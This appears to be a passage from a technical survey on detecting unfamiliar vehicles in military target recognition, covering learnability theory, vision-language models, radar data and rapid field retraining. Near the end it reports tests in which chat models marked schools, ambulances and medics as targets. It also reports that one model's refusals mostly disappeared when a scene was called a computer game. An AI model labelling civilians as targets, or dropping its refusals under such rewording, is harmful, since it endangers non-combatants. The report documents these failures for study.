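Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study the general question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They define a situation as a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknown inputs, and the share of inputs in use that are unknown. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if a single algorithm, trained only on known inputs, approaches the lowest achievable error in all of them as its training set grows.

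Their broadest theorem is that detection is not learnable for the set of all situations if the available recognizers can divide inputs into known and unknown in more than one way. For example, in one theater of war, every chip that looks like the training T-72s may be a T-72, while in another, most such chips show a foreign copy that looks the same on radar. The training images are identical, so the algorithm produces the same recognizer for both theaters, but the best recognizer accepts these chips in the first and rejects them in the second.

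This proof relies on overlap, meaning that the same image can come from a known or an unknown vehicle. Fang and colleagues therefore also considered situations without overlap. Detection is still not learnable across all of those if three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, at least one of the available recognizers would reject it.
- The recognizers have finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that they can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way.
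- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a recognizer can accept.

Ordinary neural networks generally meet the first two, and the third holds when inputs vary continuously. For fully connected networks, and for softmax or energy scores built on them, Fang and colleagues prove that detection across all non-overlapping situations is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case a large enough network suffices. The number of possible digital images is finite, but for a chip of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 brightness levels, it is more than 39,000 digits long. The theorem also applies only as the training set grows without limit, so it offers little assurance to an engineer with a few thousand chips. The later *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves impossibility results in a version of the theory fitted to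 the usual evaluation metrics.

The theorems rule out only an algorithm that works in every setting. When the known data come from a finite number of distributions and inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one recognizer can be nearly best at both accepting the knowns and rejecting every unknown under consideration. Far unknowns, which are separated from the knowns by a fixed minimum distance, are also learnable under suitable conditions. Near unknowns may overlap with the knowns, and Fang and colleagues leave open the theoretical question of when they can be detected. They also present some of their results as support for softmax and energy scores, so their theory does not fully support Li and colleagues' argument.

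Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that OOD detection is learnable in more cases under a relaxed definition. Fang and colleagues require one number of training examples to be enough for every situation in the set, while Garov and Chaudhuri also consider algorithms that may need more examples in harder situations. Such an algorithm exists if there is a minimum gap between knowns and unknowns. It accepts an input only if no situation consistent with the training data could make that input an unknown. If the known data also fit within a region of limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough for every situation. Without the gap or some other assumption, the absence of overlap between knowns and unknowns is not sufficient, even under the relaxed definition.

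For a target recognizer, the gap must exist in whatever numbers the detector uses. A T-62 and a T-72 may differ clearly in the radar image but have no gap between them in the features if the network discarded the difference.

### Replies to the argument

Pretraining on many classes tends to make a network learn more features, and Li and colleagues agree that it generally improves detection. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum-logit FPR95 of their largest model, ViT-G/14, was 56% of ResNet-50's. They stress that the larger model's irreducible error was still more than 5%. But that corresponds to an oracle AUROC slightly below 0.95, which would be excellent for an unfamiliar tank, so at this scale lost information is the smaller part of the problem. Existing scores fell well short of the oracle, and much of that gap closed when Li and colleagues chose the features with knowledge of the unknowns.

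Some of the benefit may also come from pretraining on images of the unknown classes. In a comparison of 54 models, detection jumped for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Pretraining could help in the same way with a foreign tank that appears in thousands of photographs, but not with one that nobody has photographed. Better training also doesn't always help. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that detection improved and then declined as accuracy on known classes rose. The advice from Vaze and colleagues to build a better classifier therefore has limits.

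Supporters of scores can also answer that an imperfect flag is better than none. In the earlier example of 1,000 detections, a recognizer with an FPR95 of 66.5% would still flag about 7 of the 20 novel targets, along with 49 known ones, while a closed-set recognizer would flag nothing. Whether finding seven novel targets justifies checking 49 known ones depends on the mission. By Li and colleagues' argument, however, the misses may be concentrated in certain target types. If a new tank's features overlap with the T-72's, the recognizer may miss nearly every tank of that type, and a second look with the same network won't help much. A user who treats the absence of a flag as confirmation would then repeatedly misidentify that type of tank.

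Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this kind of unevenness in documents and text. Balachandran left one document type at a time out of training, and plain Mahalanobis distance detected the missing type with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. A linear classifier trained with labeled examples of that type, using a related set of measurements, scored 0.96 to 0.99. For messages about Mac hardware in a collection of online discussions, every ordinary detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier with labels reached 0.88. The information needed to identify these messages was present, but the detectors could not use it without labeled examples. One detector initially scored 0.326 on memos because they had mistakenly been left in the training data. It scored 0.911 after they were removed.

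A third reply is that a military user could define "unknown" as a specified set of threats, such as foreign vehicles known from photographs, common decoys and local civilian traffic, and train an "other" class on examples of each. Li and colleagues regard an added class as the most natural fix if its examples represent what the recognizer will meet. Fang and colleagues' results also support this approach, since a narrower set of situations is easier to learn. However, the guarantee covers only the specified set, which excludes any vehicle that an opponent has kept hidden.

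### How much carries over to radar and infrared

Part of the argument is logical and holds for any sensor. A score can't recover a difference that the features have lost, and known examples can't determine what unknown ones look like without further assumptions. Neither point establishes how often a network loses the difference between two vehicles, or how badly a usual assumption, such as one about distance in feature space, will fail. Li and colleagues answer those questions mostly with everyday photographs, and the dog experiment uses two classes that are easy to confuse.

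Radar recognizers could do worse, because MSTAR has far fewer classes than ImageNet and a network that only has to separate seven vehicles can manage with fewer features. A network also learns little about radar echoes from internet photographs. But in Safaei and colleagues' tests on visible and thermal images, with just five known types, plain softmax did far better than the near-chance result for dogs would suggest. Their figures are averages over random choices of unknown types, including civilian vehicles, so the network could still completely confuse a particular pair of tanks.

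The oracle experiment would be a useful check on radar and infrared data. An engineer could train a recognizer without the T-72, then fit a linear classifier to separate the recognizer's features for T-72 chips from those for T-62 chips. If that classifier succeeds where the ordinary scores fail, the features contain enough information to tell the two tanks apart, and a few labeled examples may be enough to use it. If it also fails, changing the score is unlikely to help, and the network needs training that separates the two tanks in its features.

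## The view that models with an open vocabulary reduce the problem

Supporters of open-vocabulary models want the network to distinguish many more kinds of vehicle than the ten in MSTAR or the 40 in ATRNet-STAR. They would start with captioned pictures from the internet, where museums, journalists and defense ministries have named many military vehicles. A billion such pictures probably include far more types than any military training set.

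With an open-vocabulary model, the list of names is no longer fixed in training. If a new vehicle appears in a parade, an operator can type its name and start looking for it the same day. When nobody knows the exact type, a broader label may still be correct. For an unlisted tank, the label "tank" is more useful to an analyst than an incorrect "T-72".

### How a model learns to match images and text

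The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one network for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training is contrastive, which *SARLANG-1M* describes as maximizing the similarity of matched image-text pairs and minimizing that of mismatched ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the product of an image vector v and a text vector t divided by their lengths:

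s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of N images and their captions, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity of image i and caption j. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SARVLM*, give the loss for pair i as

Lᵢ = −½ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The left-hand logarithm rewards the model for picking the right caption for an image, and the right-hand one for picking the right image for a caption. The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. Ma and colleagues used a batch size of 256, so the model chooses each image's caption from 256 options that always include the right one. Training therefore never includes an image that fits none of the captions, as happens with an unlisted tank.

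To classify an image, the user writes labels such as "a photo of a T-72", the text network turns them into vectors, and the model picks the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no training images for the task.

An open-vocabulary detector makes the same comparison for parts of a picture. It proposes boxes, computes a vector for the contents of each, and compares that vector with the labels. YOLO-World, for example, combines CLIP's text network with the fast detector YOLOv8. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues explain in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) that its training applies a contrastive loss to regions and text, which ties a word like "truck" to the box around the truck instead of to the whole scene. YOLO-World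 can encode the user's list of labels once and build the result into the detector, so the text network doesn't have to run on every frame.

### Three labels and a vehicle that fits none

Suppose an operator types three labels, τ is 0.01, and the camera shows an armored bridgelayer, which carries a folding bridge on a tank hull. The similarities are invented, but the calculation is the one the model uses.

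| Label | Cosine similarity | Divided by τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 0.27 | 27 | 99.1% |
| BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle | 0.22 | 22 | 0.7% |
| ZIL-131 truck | 0.21 | 21 | 0.2% |

These are the same probabilities that the three-class recognizer gave at the start, because the gaps between the numbers are again 5 and 6. A real T-72 might have a similarity of 0.33 with its label, so a threshold of 0.30 on the raw similarity would accept the tank and reject the bridgelayer. But it would also reject a T-72 whose similarity fell to 0.28 because smoke hid half of it.

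If the operator adds "armored bridgelayer" and its similarity is 0.31, that label gets 98.2% and the T-72 drops to 1.8%. Typing two words corrects the error, but the operator has to think of bridgelayers first. Adding "other vehicle" may not work as well. Captions rarely describe what a picture doesn't show, so the phrase might have a similarity of only 0.24 with the bridgelayer, and the T-72 would still get 94.4%.

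### The list of names is still a closed set

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Dimity Miller and colleagues argue that vision-language models still make a closed-set assumption, but through their list of text queries rather than their training classes. An unknown is any object whose name is not on the list. A model trained on thousands of pictures of bridgelayers may still call one a T-72 if "bridgelayer" is not among the queries.

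They tested six image classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, showing each photograph once with all 1,000 category names to choose from and once with the correct name removed, so that any answer was wrong. They then measured how well a score for flagging unknown objects separated the correct answers given with the full list from the forced errors. With the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the score, AUROC was 0.802 for CLIP and 0.854 for LanguageBind, the best of the six.

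When the threshold kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were right, even with each model's better scoring methods. Those percentages depend on the test's unusual mix, in which errors outnumbered correct answers. FPR95, the share of errors accepted at that threshold, does not depend on the mix, and it works out to about 69% for CLIP with softmax and 53% for LanguageBind with entropy. Li and colleagues' average for softmax on other networks was 66.5%, so training on captions had not removed the problem, although the two tests used different unknowns.

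The test is hard because ImageNet has many closely related categories, such as dog breeds, so removing one name often leaves a similar one on the list. Target recognition has the same difficulty whenever a list includes the T-72 but not the T-62.

Miller and colleagues reported results for both raw cosine similarity and softmax on five models, and cosine similarity did worse on all five. For CLIP, its AUROC was 0.722, against 0.797 for softmax. The simple threshold in the bridgelayer example would therefore probably be the weaker choice. Cosine similarity also discards the length of the image vector, and Vaze and colleagues found vector length useful for spotting unknowns in ordinary classifiers.

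Detectors had more trouble. Miller and colleagues ran seven of them on 4,952 everyday photographs, each time removing the names of all the labeled objects in the picture. The detectors still drew between 113,000 and 1.5 million boxes with wrong names. A minimum score would hide many of those boxes from a user, but it did not solve the problem. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct boxes, at most 22% of the accepted boxes were correct. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted boxes correct lost more than half of the correct ones.

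### Adding queries for "none of these"

An operator can add queries meant only to match unlisted objects. Miller and colleagues tried random strings of letters, such as "braxl", and random vectors with the same average and spread as the real label vectors. They counted an image as unknown if its best match was one of these. The table shows results for CLIP and two later models of the same general kind.

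| Model | Added queries | Accuracy with the correct name listed | Share given a listed name when the correct one was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 62.1% | 100% |
| CLIP | 2,500 random words | 57.3% | 70% |
| ImageBind | None | 76.8% | 100% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 random words | 68.4% | 46% |
| SigLIP | None | 75.7% | 100% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random words | 69.0% | 52% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random vectors | 21.1% | 5% |

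With ImageBind, the random words caught more than half of the unlisted objects but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, a trade an operator might accept. With CLIP, they mostly caught high-uncertainty errors, which a threshold could have rejected anyway. The random vectors made SigLIP reject almost everything, including most images of listed objects.

Some random strings worked much better than others. "Awy" was especially good at attracting unlisted objects in ImageBind, and Miller and colleagues leave the reason open. Until someone can explain it, an engineer would have to find such strings by testing candidates on example unknown objects, and those strings might still not attract an unfamiliar tank.

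Most of the detectors already had a negative query, usually a vector of zeros. Its similarity to every region is zero, so it works like a fixed threshold. One detector, ViLD, used the word "background" instead and still produced an average of 300 wrong boxes per image. Adding more negative queries had widely varying effects. With 100 random words, the detector OV-DETR made 84% fewer errors and lost only about three points of average precision, a measure of how well it finds and names listed objects. With 100 random vectors, Detic made no errors but found only 371 objects, down from 14,670.

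Trying to list everything, the other obvious remedy, can make the problem worse. As Miller and colleagues added more nouns related to the ImageNet categories, both accuracy and the detection of unlisted objects declined. Each new name is another label the model can wrongly assign to objects already on the list. A military user who listed every armored vehicle ever built would add the names of many similar vehicles, which are the kind that cause confusion.

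Labeling targets in two steps could limit misidentification. The recognizer would first assign a broad label such as "tank" or "truck", then offer a specific type only if one matched well enough. It could then label an unfamiliar tank "tank, type unknown". The second step would still need a threshold, though, and would have to distinguish vehicles that look alike.

### Military types in photographs

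Some newer models recognise military vehicles well. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which nine models chose among 18 vehicle names, including the T-62, T-72 and T-90. The test used about 30 of the roughly 50 public photographs collected for each type. Random guessing would score 5.6%. Three of the original CLIP models scored 31% to 35%, while the largest model from Meta's newer Perception Encoder family scored 88.5% without any training on the task. The smallest model in that family scored 70.5%, ahead of an older design about twenty times its size, so better training data and methods mattered more than size.

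This is the best evidence for the view, but the photographs are public, so the models may have trained on some of them. The correct name was also always on the list, so the test measured naming but did not measure rejection. Repeating the test with "T-72" removed from the list, as Miller and colleagues did for ImageNet, would show how often a model that can recognize a T-72 calls it a T-62 or T-90 instead.

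Given only the names of the vehicle types, the model scored 55.6%. With 16 training images per type, it reached 93.3% when van Woerden and colleagues updated all its weights, and 84.0% when they trained only a new last layer. Training only the last layer made the model more fragile. When simulated snow covered 30% of the picture, its accuracy fell to 43.1%, below the 49.1% of the version with no military training. In each of those errors, the model chose the name of another military vehicle, because the list had no entry for "unknown".

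### The STORE comparison

Photographs people post online tend to show the vehicle clearly. Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors on footage from STORE, a European Defence Fund project. The 3,316 frames come from 80 videos shot in France and Norway and show T-62s, T-72s, BMP-1s, howitzers, civilian cars and people, some partly hidden by trees. The footage is not public, so no public model can have trained on it.

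Of the eight detector families in the comparison, only YOLO-World has an open vocabulary. The others have fixed lists of everyday objects, which the team mapped to "person" and "vehicle". The team also merged all the military types into "vehicle", so the results show how well the broad label works, but not whether any model can tell a T-62 from a T-72. The figures below are average precision, from 0 to 100, where a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

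| Detector | Training | All footage | From the air | From the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, fixed list | Off the shelf | 24.1 | 13.6 | 25.3 |
| YOLO-World, open vocabulary | Off the shelf | 27.1 | 15.8 | 28.3 |
| RT-DETR, fixed list | Off the shelf | 29.3 | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| YOLOv8 | Civilian drone images added | 18.6 | 16.5 | 14.7 |
| YOLO-World | Civilian drone images added | 20.6 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
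| RT-DETR | Civilian drone images added | 27.3 | 25.8 | 21.9 |

YOLO-World scored three points higher than YOLOv8, the detector it is built on, but it also trained on more varied data, so the text labels may not explain the gain. RT-DETR, which uses a fixed list of classes, scored higher than both. On a stricter version of the measure, YOLO-World scored 55.2 for large objects but only 7.9 for those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Vehicles often appear that small from a drone, and text labels can't help identify a vehicle that the detector fails to locate.

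The scores probably make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. Some predicted boxes left out a tank's gun barrel and overlapped too little with the true box to count, although an operator would have found them acceptable. The effects of location and viewpoint also can't be separated, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data "is still crucial", but they didn't measure its benefit. Their only extra training used VisDrone, a set of civilian drone images, and it improved results on aerial views but worsened them on ground views. Their conclusion is a reasonable inference from the models' low scores. Van Woerden and colleagues' result with 16 images per type supports it for naming vehicles, but not for finding them.

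### Typing a name for a radar image

Captioned radar images are rare online, so the argument from internet-scale training is weaker for SAR. Ma and colleagues tried to address this shortage with SARVLM-1M, a collection of 1.7 million image-text pairs, which they used to train a radar version of CLIP called SARCLIP. They started with a model already trained on aerial and satellite photographs, which look more like radar images than ordinary photographs do, and continued training it on SAR images.

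SARCLIP's training collection has far fewer kinds of object than its size suggests. Each training image has about five captions. Most captions come from templates such as "A SAR image of the [class]", filled in with the labels of existing datasets and then reworded by a language model. Rewording a caption doesn't add a vehicle type, so SARCLIP's radar vocabulary is mostly the combined class lists of those datasets.

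One of its tests, on MSTAR, comes close to the case of a new vehicle with a known name. Ma and colleagues removed MSTAR and two related collections of simulated and measured vehicle images from the training data, then had the model choose among the ten vehicle names. In the accuracy figures, an answer counts as right if the correct name is among the model's top five, so blind guessing on MSTAR would score 50%. *SAR-TEXT* (2025) trained a similar model on another set of captioned radar images.

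| Model | MSTAR, 10 types | SAR-VSA, 25 types | FUSAR-Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, trained on internet pictures | 48.5% | 19.5% | 57.9% |
| RemoteCLIP, trained on aerial and satellite photographs | 60.1% | 18.6% | 40.4% |
| SAR-TEXT | 51.7% | 35.6% | 74.5% |
| SARCLIP | 60.5% | 40.8% | 86.1% |

On MSTAR, SARCLIP scored about ten points above guessing and almost the same as RemoteCLIP, which had no radar training. Giving SARCLIP the name "T-72" therefore did little to help it recognize a T-72 in a radar image when it had not trained on radar images of that vehicle. It did better on SAR-VSA, where guessing would score 20%, and much better on ships. Its training data included other radar ship datasets, which may explain part of the gain. OpenCLIP scored 57.9% on ships with no radar training, which suggests that the ship test was also easier.

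SARCLIP's features contained much more information about the vehicles than it could use by matching images to text labels. When Ma and colleagues kept the image network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its features using labeled MSTAR images, the classifier named the right vehicle 86.6% of the time, counting only its top answer. That is still well below the 99% accuracy of networks built for MSTAR, and some of the information may come from the ground around the vehicle. But the result resembles Balachandran's finding in documents that labeled examples can reveal a difference the ready-made method misses. For a new vehicle, those examples would have to be radar images, which the open vocabulary was supposed to make unnecessary.

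### General-purpose models asked to mark targets

Users of chat models that accept images don't have to supply a list. In late 2026, Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI models, asked 14 models to mark military targets in drone and satellite images. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, the main drone test used about 200 computer-generated camera views, and Vals did not claim to measure accuracy in real combat. The mistakes are still informative about recognition, because some models repeatedly marked ambulances and medics treating the wounded as targets, though their training must have included many examples of both.

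NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a test with real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of its responses. A request to mark the military targets works a little like a query list with one entry. The model can answer that a building isn't a target, but the wording implies that there is at least one to mark.

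An unmarked object is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's three models never marked the school, according to NDTV, which could mean that they recognized it or that they declined the task. In the drone scenes, Albeu reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked a target in 6% of responses to a plain request and in 92% when the researchers said the scene came from a computer game. That claim gave no information about whether an object was a tank or an ambulance, so the low rate mostly reflected refusal, not doubt about what the images showed. A refusal that disappears when the user rewords the request can't replace an "unknown" output, which has to depend on the image.

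UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that these models are too slow to guide a drone in real time, and that Vals sees a more immediate risk in their use to label combat video for training autonomous targeting systems. If a chat model labels ambulances as targets, a smaller recognizer trained on those labels will treat ambulances as members of a known class and would therefore give the next one a low unknown score.

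## The view that new targets should be learned quickly in the field

SARCLIP identified MSTAR vehicles much better with labeled radar images than with text labels alone, but nobody can collect such images of a new vehicle before it appears. Supporters of rapid learning accept this delay because no training list stays complete. Opponents build new equipment, modify what they have and keep some of it hidden until a war. Supporters therefore care most about the time between the first encounter with a new type and the delivery of a recognizer that can identify it.

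*AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) recounts an example from F-35 patrols along NATO's eastern flank after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Intelligence reports placed a Russian SA-20 air defense system in the area, but an F-35 did not identify it. A US Air Force colonel suggested that the system was using a mode reserved for war. The jet flagged the object, troops updated and reloaded the data, and NATO aircraft could then identify the system. The SA-20 was a known type under new conditions, but a new type would need the same cycle.

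The US Air Force already has an organization for this work, the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing. It analyzes unfamiliar emissions from around the world and sends updated data files to aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts*. The process can take months for older aircraft and hours for a growing number of other systems.

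### From a first encounter to an updated recognizer

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, defined the task formally. The system must detect new classes, obtain labels for them, and add them without retraining from the start. A military version of the loop has seven steps:

1. The recognizer flags an input as unknown.
2. The aircraft or vehicle stores it, with the time, place and sensor settings.
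3. Software clusters stored inputs that have similar features, so an analyst can review a group at once.
4. An analyst labels each group and decides whether it needs a new class.
5. Engineers update the recognizer.
6. Testers check the new version on old and new targets.
7. The force redistributes it to every platform that needs it.

Labeling can limit how quickly a system learns new targets. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) has a person pick out the classes of interest from a potentially large number of unknowns, and *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) lists choosing which samples to label as a separate task. *Managing the unknown* (2023) warns that human labeling isn't feasible in most practical problems. It considers clustering methods for data streams promising but little studied by open-set researchers.

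The loop depends on detecting that a target is new. *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) argues that a closed-set classifier is unreliable when new classes appear, even if it can learn incrementally. An imperfect open-set recognizer only slows the loop. Suppose an update needs five chips of a new tank. A recognizer that flags 40% of them, as in the earlier example with an FPR95 of 60%, would collect five after 12 or 13 encounters on average. If the tank looked so much like a T-72 that the recognizer flagged only 5%, it would need about 100. The five chips would also tend to be those least like a T-72, so they would represent the new tank poorly.

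A person can notice the target instead, as happened with the SA-20. Intelligence also supplied the label in that case. Most research treats noticing and learning separately. Safaei and colleagues, for instance, left learning from flagged vehicles to future work. Xiao and colleagues cite one exception, a classifier by Dang and colleagues that continuously detects and learns new categories on MSTAR.

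### Learning a class without forgetting the others

In few-shot class-incremental learning, a network trains on several base classes with many images and then learns new classes in a series of sessions. It learns each new class from only a few labeled images, called shots.

The simplest way to update the network is to continue training it on the new images. If these are five image chips of a new tank, the network can reduce its loss by labeling everything "new tank", since the new images include no T-72s for which that label would be wrong. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses what it learned earlier in this way.

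Replay prevents some forgetting by mixing stored images of old classes into the new training. Distillation keeps a frozen copy of the old network and penalizes the new one for departing from its outputs. *IncSAR* (Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues, 2024) reports that most incremental methods for SAR use replay, and that replay's major problem is an imbalance between old and new classes. A network that trains on 20 stored T-72 chips and 300 chips of a new tank will tend to favor the new tank. With 300 T-72 chips and five of the new tank, it would favor the T-72. Some methods balance the classes within each training batch, and others add a layer that corrects the bias.

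Engineers can also freeze the part of the network that computes features and store one prototype per class. In Bendale and Boult's method, the prototype is the average feature vector of the class's labeled examples. The recognizer chooses the nearest prototype, or labels the input "unknown" if all of them are farther away than a fixed distance. To add a class, an engineer averages the feature vectors of its examples and stores the result as a new prototype. Computing these averages is very fast, but learning the distance measure took 15 hours for 50 categories of everyday photographs and 22 hours for 200.

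Suppose a recognizer uses two features and τ is 3. The T-72 prototype is at (8, 2) and the BMP-2 prototype at (2, 8). The recognizer has flagged five chips of a new tank, with features (7, 5), (8, 6), (6, 6), (7, 7) and (7, 6). Their average is (7, 6), which becomes the new prototype. The update changes the answers for three other chips:

| Features | What the chip shows | Before the update | After the update |
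|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) | The new tank | "Unknown" (T-72 is nearest, at 3.61) | "New tank" (1.41) |
| (7, 4) | A T-72 from an unusual angle | "T-72" (2.24) | "New tank" (2.00) |
| (6, 8) | A different unlisted vehicle | "Unknown" (BMP-2 is nearest, at 4.00) | "New tank" (2.24) |

After the update, the recognizer identified the new tank correctly but made two new errors. It misclassified a T-72, even though the T-72 prototype had not moved, because the new class now covered part of the region previously assigned to the T-72. It also stopped rejecting the other unlisted vehicle, because each new prototype adds a region in which the recognizer accepts inputs.

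An average of so few examples is also imprecise. If a feature varies by 1 unit among chips of the same vehicle, the average of five independent chips is typically off by about 0.45 units, compared with 0.1 for 100 chips. Five radar chips from one pass aren't even independent, because they show the vehicle from nearly the same side. If the features are frozen, more examples also can't restore a difference that the base training discarded.

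### Accuracy on radar images

Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, tested this kind of learning on MSTAR with funding from the European Defence Fund. Their method, DILHyFS, combines two pretrained networks and fine-tunes part of the combination on the base classes. A fixed random matrix then expands each feature vector from 512 numbers to 10,000, which makes classes easier to separate with flat boundaries. If H holds these expanded features for a chip, the prototypes are the columns of

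P = (G + λI)⁻¹C

C contains the average of H for each class, and G sums the products of every pair of features over all training images. The inverse reduces the influence of features that vary together across the classes, and λ keeps the calculation stable. The recognizer multiplies H by P and picks the class with the highest result. Because a new class only adds terms to C and G, engineers can delete the old images and still get the prototypes they would have gotten if all the images had arrived together.

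The network started with four vehicles and learned one more in each of six sessions, using five images per new vehicle. Each accuracy figure is an average over ten repetitions and covers all the classes learned up to that point.

| Method | Four base classes | After three sessions | After six sessions | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL, which uses replay and distillation | 99.5% | 65.9% | 52.1% | 47.4 |
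| ODF, which reserves feature space for new classes | 99.7% | 83.5% | 64.8% | 34.9 |
| DILHyFS | 94.5% | 85.1% | 83.6% | 10.9 |

DILHyFS finished 18.8 points ahead of ODF but still misnamed about one chip in six. Its accuracy dropped only slightly, partly because it started about five points below ODF on the base classes. In a different setup, with five vehicles as the base and the other five added together, DILHyFS fell from 90.5% to 88.7%, while ODF fell from 99.1% to 69.2%.

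The final accuracy combines old and new classes, so the drop does not measure the accuracy lost on the old ones. If all ten classes count equally, a final accuracy of 83.6% could mean that the four base classes stayed at 94.5% and the six new ones averaged 76.3%, or that the new ones averaged 94.5% and the base classes fell to 67.3%. The difference would matter a great deal to a commander who mostly faces T-72s.

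DILHyFS's early accuracy also depended on the order in which it learned the vehicles. It scored 80.2% after the first session with one order and 95.9% with another, although both ended near 84%. A unit's first update could therefore go much better or worse than an average suggests. With the second order, one of the method's two networks alone finished at 81.7%, compared with 84.0% for the pair and 67.9% for the best competing method. Most of the advantage over that competitor must therefore come from something other than combining networks, perhaps from how DILHyFS computes its prototypes.

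The main difficulty seems to be a shortage of examples. In *IncSAR*, where new classes came with much more data, Karantaidis and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 99.63% and a drop of only 0.33 points. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) needed about 25 labeled images per class to reach 90% on the ten MSTAR vehicles. Its feature extractor had trained without labels, mostly on radar images of ships, so a network can learn useful features before it has seen any military vehicle. Moving from military vehicles to very different targets is harder than the reverse. When DILHyFS learned ships and aircraft after military vehicles, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.7%.

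These tests contain only classes that the network has already learned, so they measure how well it names new vehicles after an update, but not whether it still rejects the next unfamiliar one. Bendale and Boult tested both abilities with photographs, adding classes in stages while showing the system up to 500 unknown categories. Their method remained far better than the same type of classifier without a rejection rule.

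### Project Overwatch

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that it had flown an F-35 with an AI model that identifies emitters. The test, which the company calls Project Overwatch, took place at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The company says the model resolved ambiguities among emitters and showed its own identification on the pilot's display. Engineers then used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model "within minutes" and reloaded it for the next flight, all within one mission planning cycle.

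The flight is evidence that engineers can complete the loop on an operational type of aircraft. Lockheed Martin did not publish the model's error rates, the number of emitter classes, or how the unknown emitters were found. If the engineers knew in advance which emitters were new, the flight did not test the flagging step, which the rest of the loop depends on. The company also did not say what tests the retrained model passed before it was reloaded, or how accurately it identified the old emitters afterwards.

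Retraining is only part of the delay. Trevithick notes that nobody outside the company knows how long the engineers took to get the data and send the update back to the jet. Since the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing can already update some systems in hours, the retraining figure isn't enough to estimate the time saved. Breaking Defense reports that Lockheed Martin paid for the project itself. Its announcement therefore also promotes a product.

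### The US Army's trials

The US Army tried rapid model training with soldiers in November 2025, during the 4th Infantry Division's Ivy Sting 2 exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said in a press briefing transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) that the team had spent a week training models to recognize "hulks", old vehicles used as artillery targets on the range. The models received video from a drone and nominated a tank for a fire mission. ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025) adds that soldiers trained and deployed the models with industry partners, and that the target type was the T-72.

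Ellis acknowledged that the team had proved the concept against only one target and knew roughly where it was. He said the system made the division faster but gave no figure. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) reports that the next challenge is to add targets and have the AI tell them apart. A model trained on old hulks at one range may also learn the background there, as Shaya's experiment with MSTAR backgrounds suggests, and do worse on a working tank elsewhere.

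Joseph Welch, who leads the Army's command-and-control program, doesn't expect soldiers to do much manual training. He told the briefing that soldiers' responses to the model's recommendations also train it, and that soldiers can quickly reject false targets. That feedback helps correct false alarms, but the model gets no feedback on a tank it never recommends. If soldiers accepted a wrong name for a target, their feedback would reinforce the error.

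Local updates must also run on the equipment a unit carries. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, quotes Colonel Chris Anderson's warning that AI has few storage or computing limits at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". Updating a prototype takes little computing power, while retraining a large network may require a connection to a distant data center.

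In 2026, the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and command systems, adapted its target recognition for new drone missions with an operational unit, according to ExecutiveGov. The Army plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. An engineer at the center described the aim as "rapid AiTR [aided target recognition] adaptation". ExecutiveGov's account includes no accuracy figures or update times.

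### Does every update need a new test?

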